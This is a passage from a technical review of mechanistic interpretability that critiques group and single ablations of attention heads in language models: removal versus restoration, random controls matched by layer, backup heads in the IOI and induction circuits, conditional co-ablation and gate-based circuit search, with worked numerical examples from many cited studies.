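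Measuring only removal or only restoration can leave important heads off the list of candidates, as the rankings by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show for the IOI task with unrelated names. The four backup name movers that most resemble the primary ones ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 (the size of the circuit) by removal, but only one did by restoration. A candidate list should therefore draw on both rankings.

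Li and colleagues scored whole groups of heads on both removal and restoration, because zeroing heads can weaken a behaviour just by disrupting the model, while inserting other values can change an answer that the model would have kept after a removal. Pythia-410M read sequences of the letters B and C in different proportions, and the score measured how much its preference between two words depended on the proportion. Zeroing one head removed 91% of this dependence when the Bs came first, but zeroing twelve heads removed only 66% when the Cs came first. Before any heads were zeroed, the dependence was about eight times as large with the Cs first, and each ordering supplied only one pair of prompts. Still, the results suggest that a cause can be concentrated in one head on one kind of prompt and shared among several on another.

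### Removing heads cumulatively

A cumulative ablation removes the top head, then the top two, and so on, and plots the score against the number removed. Researchers should rank the heads on one set of prompts and measure the curve on another. Otherwise, chance errors that raise a head's rank can also exaggerate its effect on the curve. For example, if 144 heads have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.26.

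*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers remove progressively larger sets of heads from a fixed ranking until none are left, then repeat this with five random orders. All the curves must meet at the end because every head has been removed, which gives another check on the code. But the random sets matched the ranked ones only in size, not in layer. Heads in early layers feed much of the rest of the model, so a better control takes as many heads from each layer as the ranked set does.

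The shape of the curve suggests how the heads share the cause.

| Cumulative removal curve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Drops sharply, then stays flat | A few heads carry the effect, or all the heads are needed |
| Falls steadily, by the sum of the single effects | Many additive shares |
| Stays flat, then falls | Redundancy or a ceiling |
| Falls no faster than for matched random sets | Nothing special about the chosen heads |
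| Rises | The removed heads work against the answer |

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations in the first row by changing the order in which they remove heads. If one head carries the effect, the drop comes only when they remove that head. If every head is needed, as with reader C, the drop comes at the first removal, no matter which head they remove.

Real cases can fall between these types. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching a handful of top heads recovered most of the behavioural effect, while patching the same number of random heads recovered almost none. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a name-based shortcut in a model with 448 heads. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed positive single-head effects and the top twenty for 44%, compared with 2% and 4% if all heads had equal shares. Summing only the positive estimates also adds in noise, so a curve measured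 on new prompts is better evidence than these percentages.

Huang compared five chosen heads with random ones on held-out copying prompts. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five. These are averages of single removals, so they don't measure how the five heads combine. The same removals lowered the log-probability on addition by about 0.27. The difference between the tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The five heads may therefore matter for text in general rather than specifically for copying.

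Heads found for a different task make a good control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits of heads and MLP blocks on six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

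A group of heads can be so large that too few others remain for a fair control. When Wang looked for the heads responsible for induction in Pythia-2.8B, the group had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1% of the capacity for induction. Because the group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, a layer-matched control had to share 222 heads with it. Removing that control destroyed 90.5% of the capacity, while removing 443 heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9%. Neither control gives a clean comparison, because the first contains half of the group and the second comes from different layers.

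### Separating attention from MLPs

Small head effects may also mean that MLPs wrote most of the state. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases where language models got the sign of a mathematical answer wrong. The best single head had less than 7% of the MLPs' joint effect, and removing it corrected none of the errors. In a Qwen model, even a whole attention layer did not carry the wrong sign.

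Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate exactly how much of the state along a direction came from heads and how much from MLPs, but this doesn't show what the MLPs relied on. Suppose the state is 10, of which the MLPs wrote 9 and the heads 1. If removing all the heads lowers it to 9, the heads contributed only what they wrote. If it falls to 2, the MLPs also needed information from the heads. If the researcher then repeats the removal while holding the MLPs' writes at their normal values, the state should be 9.

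When a group mixes heads and MLPs, the random set it is compared with needs the same mix. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components that Li and Subramani considered but made up as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set chosen without regard to component type would contain far fewer MLPs, so removing it would seem misleadingly harmless.

### Testing groups that are active together

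Researchers can also form the groups for these tests without a ranking, as Xu (2026) did in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* by grouping heads that were active together. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded whether a head's strongest attention weight was above or below that head's median, and clustered heads whose readings tended to go together. Heads can be active together just because they respond to the same input, so Xu also removed each group and compared the damage with that from removing five random groups of the same size. A group passed this "closure" test if removing it raised the loss (the model's prediction error), lowered the accuracy and the correct token's logit, and had an effect clearly different from that of the random removals.

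Groups of heads in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B passed the test, but a group in OLMoE did not. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. The table shows the results on natural text.

| Model | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random groups | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 |
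| OLMoE, texts where the group appeared | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 |

Xu found the OLMoE group after sorting the texts by which experts they used. In one of the four subsets, the clusters matched known types of head better than clusters from random splits did, by 3.05 standard deviations, so the group was not a statistical accident. But removing it lowered the loss, even more on other texts than on the ones where Xu had found it. The heads were active together, but on average their combined output made the predictions worse.

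Xu regards the right token's raw logit as the most reliable of the three measures, but this is doubtful. In Pythia 1B, that logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit, so the logarithm must have fallen by 2.95. Competing logits fell by nearly as much as the right token's, so its probability barely changed. Xu takes the difference between the changes in logit and loss as a sign that later layers rebuilt the missing output, but a shift shared by all the logits would also produce it. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that this group of heads matters.

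The passes have other limits. Xu chose and tested the groups on the same texts. On natural text, the random groups had the same number of heads but were not matched by layer. Both models also passed on artificial repeated sequences, but OLMo 1B got only 1% of those right before any removal, so its score had little room to fall. A pass shows that a group matters, but researchers would still need to remove heads one at a time to find out how many are responsible.

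### Does removing many heads simply break the model?

The main objection to group ablation is that it can put the model into states it never enters on real text. The score might then fall because later layers can't process the strange input, rather than because they lack the heads' information.

Replacing the heads' writes with values from real prompts helps, but the combination can still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. A group ablation similarly combines some heads' writes from one prompt with everything else from another.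 The result is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate computations that the model doesn't normally use.

Replacing an output with a real value from another input also tends to change it more than replacing it with an average. Two random samples typically differ by about 1.4 times as much as one sample differs from the mean. This may be why Kousar and Zia found that replacing a block's output with its output on another image did significantly more damage than using the average in 7 of 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

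To control for the size of the change, they also shuffled the coordinates of the change that an ablation makes to the residual stream, and added the shuffled version instead. It had the same size and entered at the same place, but no longer matched what the block had computed. For groups of blocks, they used the same shuffle for all blocks at the same stage of the network, so that changes that reinforced each other before the shuffle still did afterward.

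Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest model lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, seven times the sum of the effects of removing each block alone. The shuffled changes lowered it by 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of their own single effects. So disturbing a model in several places at once can produce part of the excess over the sum, even without any redundancy. For three of the four strongest-interacting pairs of attention blocks, the shuffled changes explained nearly all of the excess. These experiments removed whole blocks from image models, but the same control would work for heads in a language model.

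Comparing several types of ablation helps show what the damage depends on. Zeroing a head removes even its average output, which mean ablation keeps, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes. If both methods do similar damage, losing the average output probably isn't the main problem. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school maths problems by 40.6%, mean ablation of the same heads reduced it by 36.3%, and zeroing five random heads reduced it by 6.0%.

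However, the choice of method can greatly affect the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing both the replacement values and the way of averaging scores across prompts produced an almost entirely different circuit for the same task. The overlap was 0.086 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Simple breakage doesn't explain every joint effect. For example, it doesn't explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage on the IOI task than removing 26.

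A more direct check is to repair the state after removing the group. The researcher measures how far the state fell along the chosen direction, then adds that amount back while the heads' writes are still missing. If the behaviour returns, the group mattered mainly through that state. If it doesn't, the removal also did damage elsewhere, and the joint removal effect overstates how much the heads contributed through the state.

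## Do real models build important states from many small contributions?

Some do, but fewer than the number of papers reporting "distributed" effects suggests. The best evidence comes from induction, the copying of repeated text. The best-known induction heads account for only part of this ability, while a larger group that includes them accounts for nearly all of it. In two other studies, the researchers tested too few heads, or measured their effects too coarsely, to tell whether the cause was spread across many heads or was one they had missed.

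### Contributions that overlap on one answer

Factual recall is an early example. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution, split by the position each head read from, and found four kinds of contribution. Subject heads read from "The Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote many countries.

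Most of these contributions are unreliable alone. A subject head that extracts sports promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for a country. But suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then leads with 4, although each group alone would leave it tied with another word.

Direct logit attribution guarantees that the contributions add up, but Chughtai and colleagues discovered that they also differ in kind and overlap on the right answer. This is good evidence that several components build the final state together, but we can't use it to predict what removing several of them would do.

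The choice of score can also hide some contributors. A relation head that adds 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain" adds nothing to the difference between them. Chughtai and colleagues raise the same issue about the IOI task, where "Mary" minus "John" leaves out whatever makes the model expect a name at all. When they patched the strongest relation heads, performance didn't fall on average. They inferred that these heads ignore the subject, but someone searching for important heads could have concluded that the heads do nothing.

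### Steering beyond the model's own values

The gap between the effects of steering and ablation in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is hard to interpret because the two interventions changed different things. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports results for 50 prompts in which both players had always defected. Llama-3-8B gave "Cooperate" a probability of 0.393, counting only the two action words. Steering raised this to 0.974 by adding a unit-length direction, multiplied by 15, to the state at three layers and every token position. Ablating a head only removes what that head normally writes.

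They also set the state's component along this direction to fixed values, at one layer and only at the last position. The probability rose steadily from 0 at a value of −30 to 0.925 at +30. At a value of 0, which deletes the direction at that point, the probability was apparently 0.389, almost the same as without intervention. If so, the model's own component along this direction makes little difference on these prompts, and there is hardly any effect to divide among the heads. The swing of 0.6 would then come almost entirely from values the experimenters chose.

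The direction may not match how the state normally varies, either. When the researchers extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the results nearly coincided with one another but were almost perpendicular to the original. Setting the component along the new direction to +30 raised the probability of cooperation to at most 0.51.

The choice of heads is a separate problem. The five heads attended most to the opponent's past moves, but the model's tendency to cooperate seems to come from the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the late rise in the probability of cooperation disappeared. The original words also appear in the payoff table and the instructions, where other heads may attend to them.

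The last layer looks like a better place to search. When the unembedding was applied to the state after each layer, the probability of "Cooperate" fell from 0.952 after the second-to-last layer to 0.393 after the last. It would have been worth removing the last layer's heads and MLP, but the paper ablated layer 10 as a whole instead.

The joint effect of the five heads, 0.041, is smaller than the largest single effect, 0.072. If each head contributed a small share of the same effect, their joint effect would be larger than that of any one head, so some of these heads must oppose or compensate for each other. The experiment does not show that many heads share the effect.

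### Effects the size of a rounding step

The measurements in a second case are too coarse to settle the question. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, which equal the number chosen. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The score was the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3".

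At layer 14, the heads' outputs at the last position were replaced with their average outputs on either the pleasure prompts or the pain prompts. The table shows the difference in score between the two replacements.

| What they replaced | Pleasure minus pain |
|---|---|
| Head 0 or head 1 | 0 |
| Head 2 or head 3 | 0.063 each |
| Heads 1 to 3 together | 0 |
| All 16 heads | 0.188 |
| The layer's whole attention output | 0.063 |

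Bianco and Shiller conclude that the effect is distributed across several heads. However, the scores in their tables are all multiples of 1/16 or 1/32, as one would expect from bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format whose values between 8 and 16 are spaced 1/16 (0.0625) apart. The paper doesn't state which format it used. If it used bfloat16 and the logits were between 8 and 16, the effects of heads 2 and 3 are each one rounding step, and the effect of all 16 heads is three steps.

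Each rounded logit can be off by half a step, and each table entry compares four logits, so rounding alone could shift an entry by up to 0.125. The true effect of all 16 heads could then be anywhere from 0.063 to 0.313. If the heads shared an effect of 0.188 equally, each would contribute 0.012, less than a fifth of a step and too little for the experiment to detect. The table gives individual results only for heads 0 to 3, so the experiment also couldn't have identified a single responsible head among the other 12.

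The last two rows of the table also give an idea of the error. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' writes, so replacing all the heads with their averages should have nearly the same effect as replacing the sum with its average. The two needn't match exactly, because Gemma 2 normalises the sum. The results differ by 0.125, twice the largest single-head effect.

More prompts might have averaged out some of the rounding, but the study seems to have used only two. Its correlations between steering strength and choice use 38 data points for 19 strengths, or two per strength. Averaging two prompts would also explain why some scores are multiples of 1/32.

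The comparison between pain and pleasure also leaves out most of what determines the choice. In a preliminary test, the model always chose 3 when the prompt mentioned neither. When the prompt gave the intensity as a number, it chose 2 in 99% of valid responses for pain and 98% for pleasure. Since both lead to the same answer, exchanging one for the other shouldn't change it much. Replacing the whole state at the last position after layer 15 with either average left the score unchanged at 1.25. Comparing the pain prompts with the neutral ones would test the state that changes the choice.

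### Attention across thirteen layers

A study of models that detect tampering provides stronger evidence, although its head ablations are also limited. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their residual stream and to name the concept it represented. The trained version of Gemma 2 9B detected 90.8% of the vectors for concepts not used in training, with no false alarms.

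The researchers added the vector at layer 28, then looked for the heads that turned it into a report. Removing the five most important heads in any one later layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. But each test removed only five of the 208 heads in the 13 later layers, since Gemma 2 9B has 16 heads per layer. A detection rate, like accuracy, can also stay high while the model's confidence falls. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest self-repair as an explanation, but removing the top five heads from all 13 layers at once would have better tested whether the cause is spread out.

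They came closer to such a test by freezing attention. They added the vector but held the attention outputs of some later layers at the values they would have had without the vector. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much of the vector's effect on the detection score remained for three concepts.

| Frozen layers | Anger | Fear | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
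| 29–30 | 50% | 125% | 23% |
| 29–34 | 44% | 75% | 10% |
| 29–37 | 36% | 57% | −9% |
| 29–41 | 12% | 30% | −9% |

For "anger", freezing the first two layers removed half of the effect, and freezing the next eleven removed most of the rest. For "love", the first two layers accounted for over three-quarters of the effect. For "fear", freezing the first two layers slightly increased the score, and 30% of the effect remained even with all 13 frozen. Three concepts with such different patterns are too few to reliably estimate how much each layer contributes.

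The results show that detection depends on attention, and those for "anger" and "fear" suggest that several layers take part. It is still unclear how many heads are involved. It could be one in each of the 13 layers, or all 208 heads in those layers. The evidence supports a cause spread across layers, but it doesn't show whether that cause consists of many small effects from individual heads.

### Copying a repeated sequence

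Wang's experiments on induction are stronger because they removed whole groups of heads, chosen without ranking the heads by their effects. Wang used only the weights to calculate how closely the directions each head writes match the directions each later head reads. Wang then used a standard clustering method to divide the network of unusually strong matches into groups. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five heads that behaved most like induction heads.

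To test copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The induction gain is the drop in the model's average loss from the first 128 tokens to the repeat. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21. Wang then replaced the outputs of various sets of heads with their average outputs and measured how much of the gain disappeared.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Gain lost | Gain lost, matched random heads (median) |
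|---|---|---|---|
| Five known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Head 4.11 is a previous-token head. It records at each position which token came before, and induction heads use this to find what followed a token's earlier occurrence. Removing it alone has almost no effect. Removing the other 24 heads destroys 13.5% of the gain, which isn't clearly more than chance, since removing one of the five random sets of 24 destroyed 36.1%. But removing all 25 together destroys 72.9%, 57.5 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects.

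This is strong evidence of redundancy between head 4.11 and the others. Some of the 24 can probably supply the same information about previous tokens. But this doesn't show that all 24 matter, since a single backup for head 4.11 could produce these numbers. Wang describes the group's less prominent members as having almost no effect individually, but the published tables only report results for removing all 24 together.

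Whether the heads' joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects depends on how they are grouped. Wang adds the effects of the five induction heads, head 4.11 and the other 24 heads, which sum to 76.2%, less than the joint effect of 94.7%. If head 4.11 and the other 24 count as one group, the sum is 60.8% plus 72.9%, or 133.7%. This exceeds the joint effect partly because a model can't lose much more than all of its gain. The excess also fits how induction works, since the heads that copy a token depend on the heads that help locate it.

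Wang repeated the experiment in five more models. An asterisk marks controls that had to include some heads from the group itself.

| Model | Group size | Five strongest induction heads | Group without them | Whole group | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
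| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3%* | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1%* | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5%* | 2.9% |

The result is clearest in GPT-2 medium. Its five strongest induction heads account for only 4.7% of the gain, while the group of 47 that includes them accounts for 93.4% and random groups account for 2%. The effect of all 47 together is 13.3 points larger than the separate effects of the five and the other 42 added up, as one would expect if each set can partly replace the other.

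But the 4.7% figure understates the importance of those five heads. Removing them raised the loss on the repeated tokens from 0.20 to 0.62, so the typical probability of the right token fell from 82% to 54%. This is a small change in the score because the loss would have to rise above 12 for the whole gain to disappear.

Two of the other models provide little evidence. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads was nearly as harmful as removing the group, and Wang doesn't count that result as evidence. In GPT-2 large, removing the group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 120. A model with that much general damage would probably fail at copying no matter what the removed heads normally did.

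Pythia-2.8B has the largest group, at 443 heads, but the number that contribute could be far smaller. The important heads are probably inside the group, since removing as many heads from outside it did little damage. The layer-matched control left 221 of the group's heads in place. If many heads in the group could each produce the gain alone, those 221 should have preserved more of it. The result fits better with a few indispensable heads, or with a process that needs most of the group.

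MLP neurons may be a better example of many small contributors. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how closely their outputs match what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 1,000 reduced the gain by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. No small set near the top of the ranking is responsible for this loss, since removing the top 100 reduced the gain by only 0.6% and removing the top 300 by 3.4%.

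Ten times as many neurons had about 32 times the effect, so equal, additive shares can't explain the results. The neurons may be partly redundant. The way the effect is scored may also contribute, because a loss close to 0 barely changes with the first bit of damage. The ranking is based on the weights, so some of the most influential neurons may be further down the list.

### When a handful of heads is enough

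Some large effects need far fewer heads. *Representations in Motion* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on whether statements were true or false, with instructions either to be honest or to lie. The experiment inserted each head's average output under the lying instructions into honest runs, one head at a time. Most of the model's 1,024 heads had little or no effect on the answer. The strongest were concentrated in layers 13 to 15, and inserting a handful of them together recovered most of the effect.

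This is a restoration experiment, so a few heads could be enough to change the answer even if many more normally contribute, as with reader B. The weak effect of random heads doesn't rule this out, because random heads would also have a weak effect if 50 heads could pass on the instruction and the other 974 had nothing to do with it. Replacing the top heads' outputs during lying runs with their honest values would show whether other heads can take over.

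The inserted values may also favour a result in which only a few heads matter. They are averages over many statements, so they can carry only what the lying prompts have in common, such as the instruction to lie. A few heads might be enough to transmit that, even if many others help determine whether a particular statement is true.

Still, the search covered every head, which makes it much more thorough than the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Llama-3-8B also has 1,024 heads, so removing each one in turn on the 50 Prisoner's Dilemma prompts would take 51,200 runs. With the 2,000 examples used at most in the lying experiment, it would take about 2 million runs. The 51,200 runs could show whether a few untested heads have large effects on the choice between cooperation and defection. If none do, the next step would be to remove heads in groups.

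## How do group ablations recover the heads involved?

Removing heads in groups can reveal effects that single removals miss, but researchers first have to choose the groups. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form $2^{144}$ sets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing them all at a million sets a second would take about $7 \times 10^{29}$ years. Testing all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios is manageable, but there are 3.8 trillion sets of eight. Even removing the three primary name movers and one backup takes a set of four.

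Researchers can avoid testing every set of heads by removing heads already known to matter and retesting the others, comparing the heads identified by removal with those identified by restoration, or training an algorithm to pick promising sets.

### Removing the known heads first

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, starts from a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. It removes each other head in turn and measures how much the output changes, first in the normal model and then with $S$ already removed. A backup should have a larger effect when $S$ is removed. An irrelevant head should have almost no effect either time, and an important head that works independently of $S$ should have about the same effect both times.

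The measurement covers the whole output, not just the two names. Let $p_i$ be the normal probability of token $i$ and $v_i$ the change in its logit. The size of the change is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the normal probabilities. If a removal lowers every logit by 1, the probabilities stay the same and $\mathcal{E}$ is 0. If it lowers only the logit of a token with probability 0.5, again by 1, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.25. For small changes, half of $\mathcal{E}$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs.

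A head's score is the growth in this quantity:

$$\mathrm{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_\varnothing$ is the vector of logits in the normal run, and the other subscripts list the heads that are missing. Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 283 runs per prompt on top of the normal one. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, scoring took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

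The method saves time by measuring the interactions together. The change in a head's effect is the sum of the interaction terms for every group that combines that head with one or more primary heads. Two measurements per head are enough to get this sum, but they don't show which primary head a backup head stands in for.

### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Suppose that the primary heads supply $q = 1$ when present and $q = 0$ when missing. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both write 1, and the logits are

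$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1 - q)\,b\,\right] w$$

where $w$ is the change in the logits that supports the right answer. The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula at all.

While the primaries are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup head $b$ writes, so removing $b$ changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is 0. The same is true of the irrelevant head $n$, which writes the same value as $b$. Any score based only on a head's write, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone must therefore be the same for both heads. Once the primaries are removed, the bracket equals $b$. Removing the backup then lowers the result by $w$, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

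The proof shows only that such a pair can exist. In trained models, backups may look different from irrelevant heads, as they do in GPT-2 small.

### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight backup name movers of the IOI circuit. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

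| Ranking of the 141 heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single removal, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Single removal, primaries already gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 |
| Ratio between the two | 0.984 |

An earlier version of the paper reported 0.91 for growth and 0.82 for AtP\*. A score of 0.941 means that a typical backup outranks about 125 of the 133 other heads. Measuring effects only after removing the primaries works less well, because heads that always matter also rank high. Subtracting each head's original effect moves those heads down the ranking. This also works with gradients, where subtracting the intact model's AtP\* scores from the damaged model's gives 0.938.

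AtP\* is the best attribution score for the intact model, but other methods that also remove nothing are better at finding these backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the primary name movers gives 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96, though this requires knowing what name movers do.

The growth score depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these trios instead of the name movers, the score's ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups are not just heads that react to any damage. The score also distinguishes the backups from other late heads. All eight backups are in the last three layers, and the ROC-AUC is still 0.909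 when only the heads in those layers are ranked.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a primary set. The set doesn't have to be complete, since removing only one of the three name movers gives a score of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm, with one head from outside the circuit lowering the score to 0.92 and four lowering it to 0.74. A researcher also can't choose the primaries by their removal effects if backups hide those effects. In this circuit, direct logit attribution can identify them instead. Among the heads that attend to the right name and copy it, the three with the largest direct effects are the primary name movers.

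The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. It contains five heads that attend to the name and copy it but have small direct effects, and three of the five are also on the original list. Growth scores 0.983 on this second list, and single removal scores 0.444.

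### From a good ranking to a good list

A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still produce a poor short list. The eight heads with the largest growth include only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 include six. Gong and colleagues removed the primaries together with the top eight and compared the result with removing the primaries and the known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the top eight. This is only a modest improvement on chance, though they describe it as a close match.

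Some of the unlisted heads probably belong on the list, however. When Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the known backups instead. A method that found only the labelled heads would miss some of the compensation.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues tried twelve combinations of prompt template and primary set, and held each head fixed to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The rank correlation between a head's contribution and its growth averaged 0.12, which is reliably above zero but too low to predict which individual heads do the repairing.

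They also tested induction in eight other models. For each method, they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads the method chose, then divided the damage by the damage from removing the same four plus ten random heads. Choosing heads by growth did more damage than choosing them at random in all eight models, with an average ratio of 6.70. But AtP\*, which scores heads using only the intact model, averaged 6.86. One Qwen model, where the ratio was above 22, raised both averages considerably. Conditional co-ablation may have little advantage here because models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads as they do for the loss of name movers, as Rushing and Nanda noted.

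### Combining removal and restoration

Gate-based search, from Chen and colleagues, doesn't need a primary set. It works on connections between components rather than on whole heads, and relies on the fact that removal misses OR gates while restoration misses AND gates. The procedure has three steps:

1. Search for important connections by removing them from a clean run.
2. Search again by restoring them in a corrupted run.
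3. Compare the two lists. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those on both lists belong to ADDER gates.

The method produces a single circuit by adding each connection's two effects before deciding whether to keep the connection. This works with several kinds of search. For gradient methods, it means adding the slope in the clean run to the slope in the corrupted run, which is much like sampling EAP-IG's path only at its two ends.

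Chen and colleagues compared these circuits with ones found by removal alone, on three tasks in GPT-2 small. They used a greedy search, a gradient method and a learned mask, which trains a number for each connection that determines whether to keep it. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, removing those found by the combined method did more damage, as expected if they contain more of the redundant connections. The difference was largest for the gradient method, which finds none of the inputs to an OR gate by removal alone, while the other two usually find one.

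The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of runs disagreed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, adding restoration reduced the average number of disagreements by 127 for the greedy search and by 510 for the learned mask. The gradient method involves little randomness, and its average fell by only about 15.

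However, except with the gradient method, the combined circuits weren't clearly better at reproducing the model's behaviour when everything else was replaced. The theory predicts this, because an OR gate needs only one input to keep working. The extra connections are useful for identifying which other inputs could keep it working.

The gate labels depend on the relative lengths of the two lists. If the removal list is much longer, it will contain many ADDER connections that the restoration list leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore make the lists about equally long. But if the lists are exactly the same length, the number of connections found only on the removal list must equal the number found only on the restoration list. The method would then report equal numbers of AND and OR connections in any model, so those totals don't measure how common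 each gate is.

Both searches miss some heads, such as those behind the earlier reader that needs at least five of its ten heads. They also miss a backup that writes nothing until its primary is removed. The backup's normal output is 0, so removing it from a clean run changes nothing, and restoring that output to a corrupted run adds nothing. Conditional co-ablation would find this backup. Gate-based search finds the IOI backups more easily because several of them already write towards the right name in a normal run.

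### Two rock throwers

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, takes a different approach, drawn from the philosophy of causation. In an example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead. So Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it made no difference to whether the bottle broke.

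One solution is to hold part of what actually happened fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so suppose that it still doesn't hit when Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw makes a difference. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

In a transformer, the witnesses are later heads that the experimenter pins to their normal outputs so that they can't compensate. For a set of heads $M$ and witnesses $W$, the removal effect becomes

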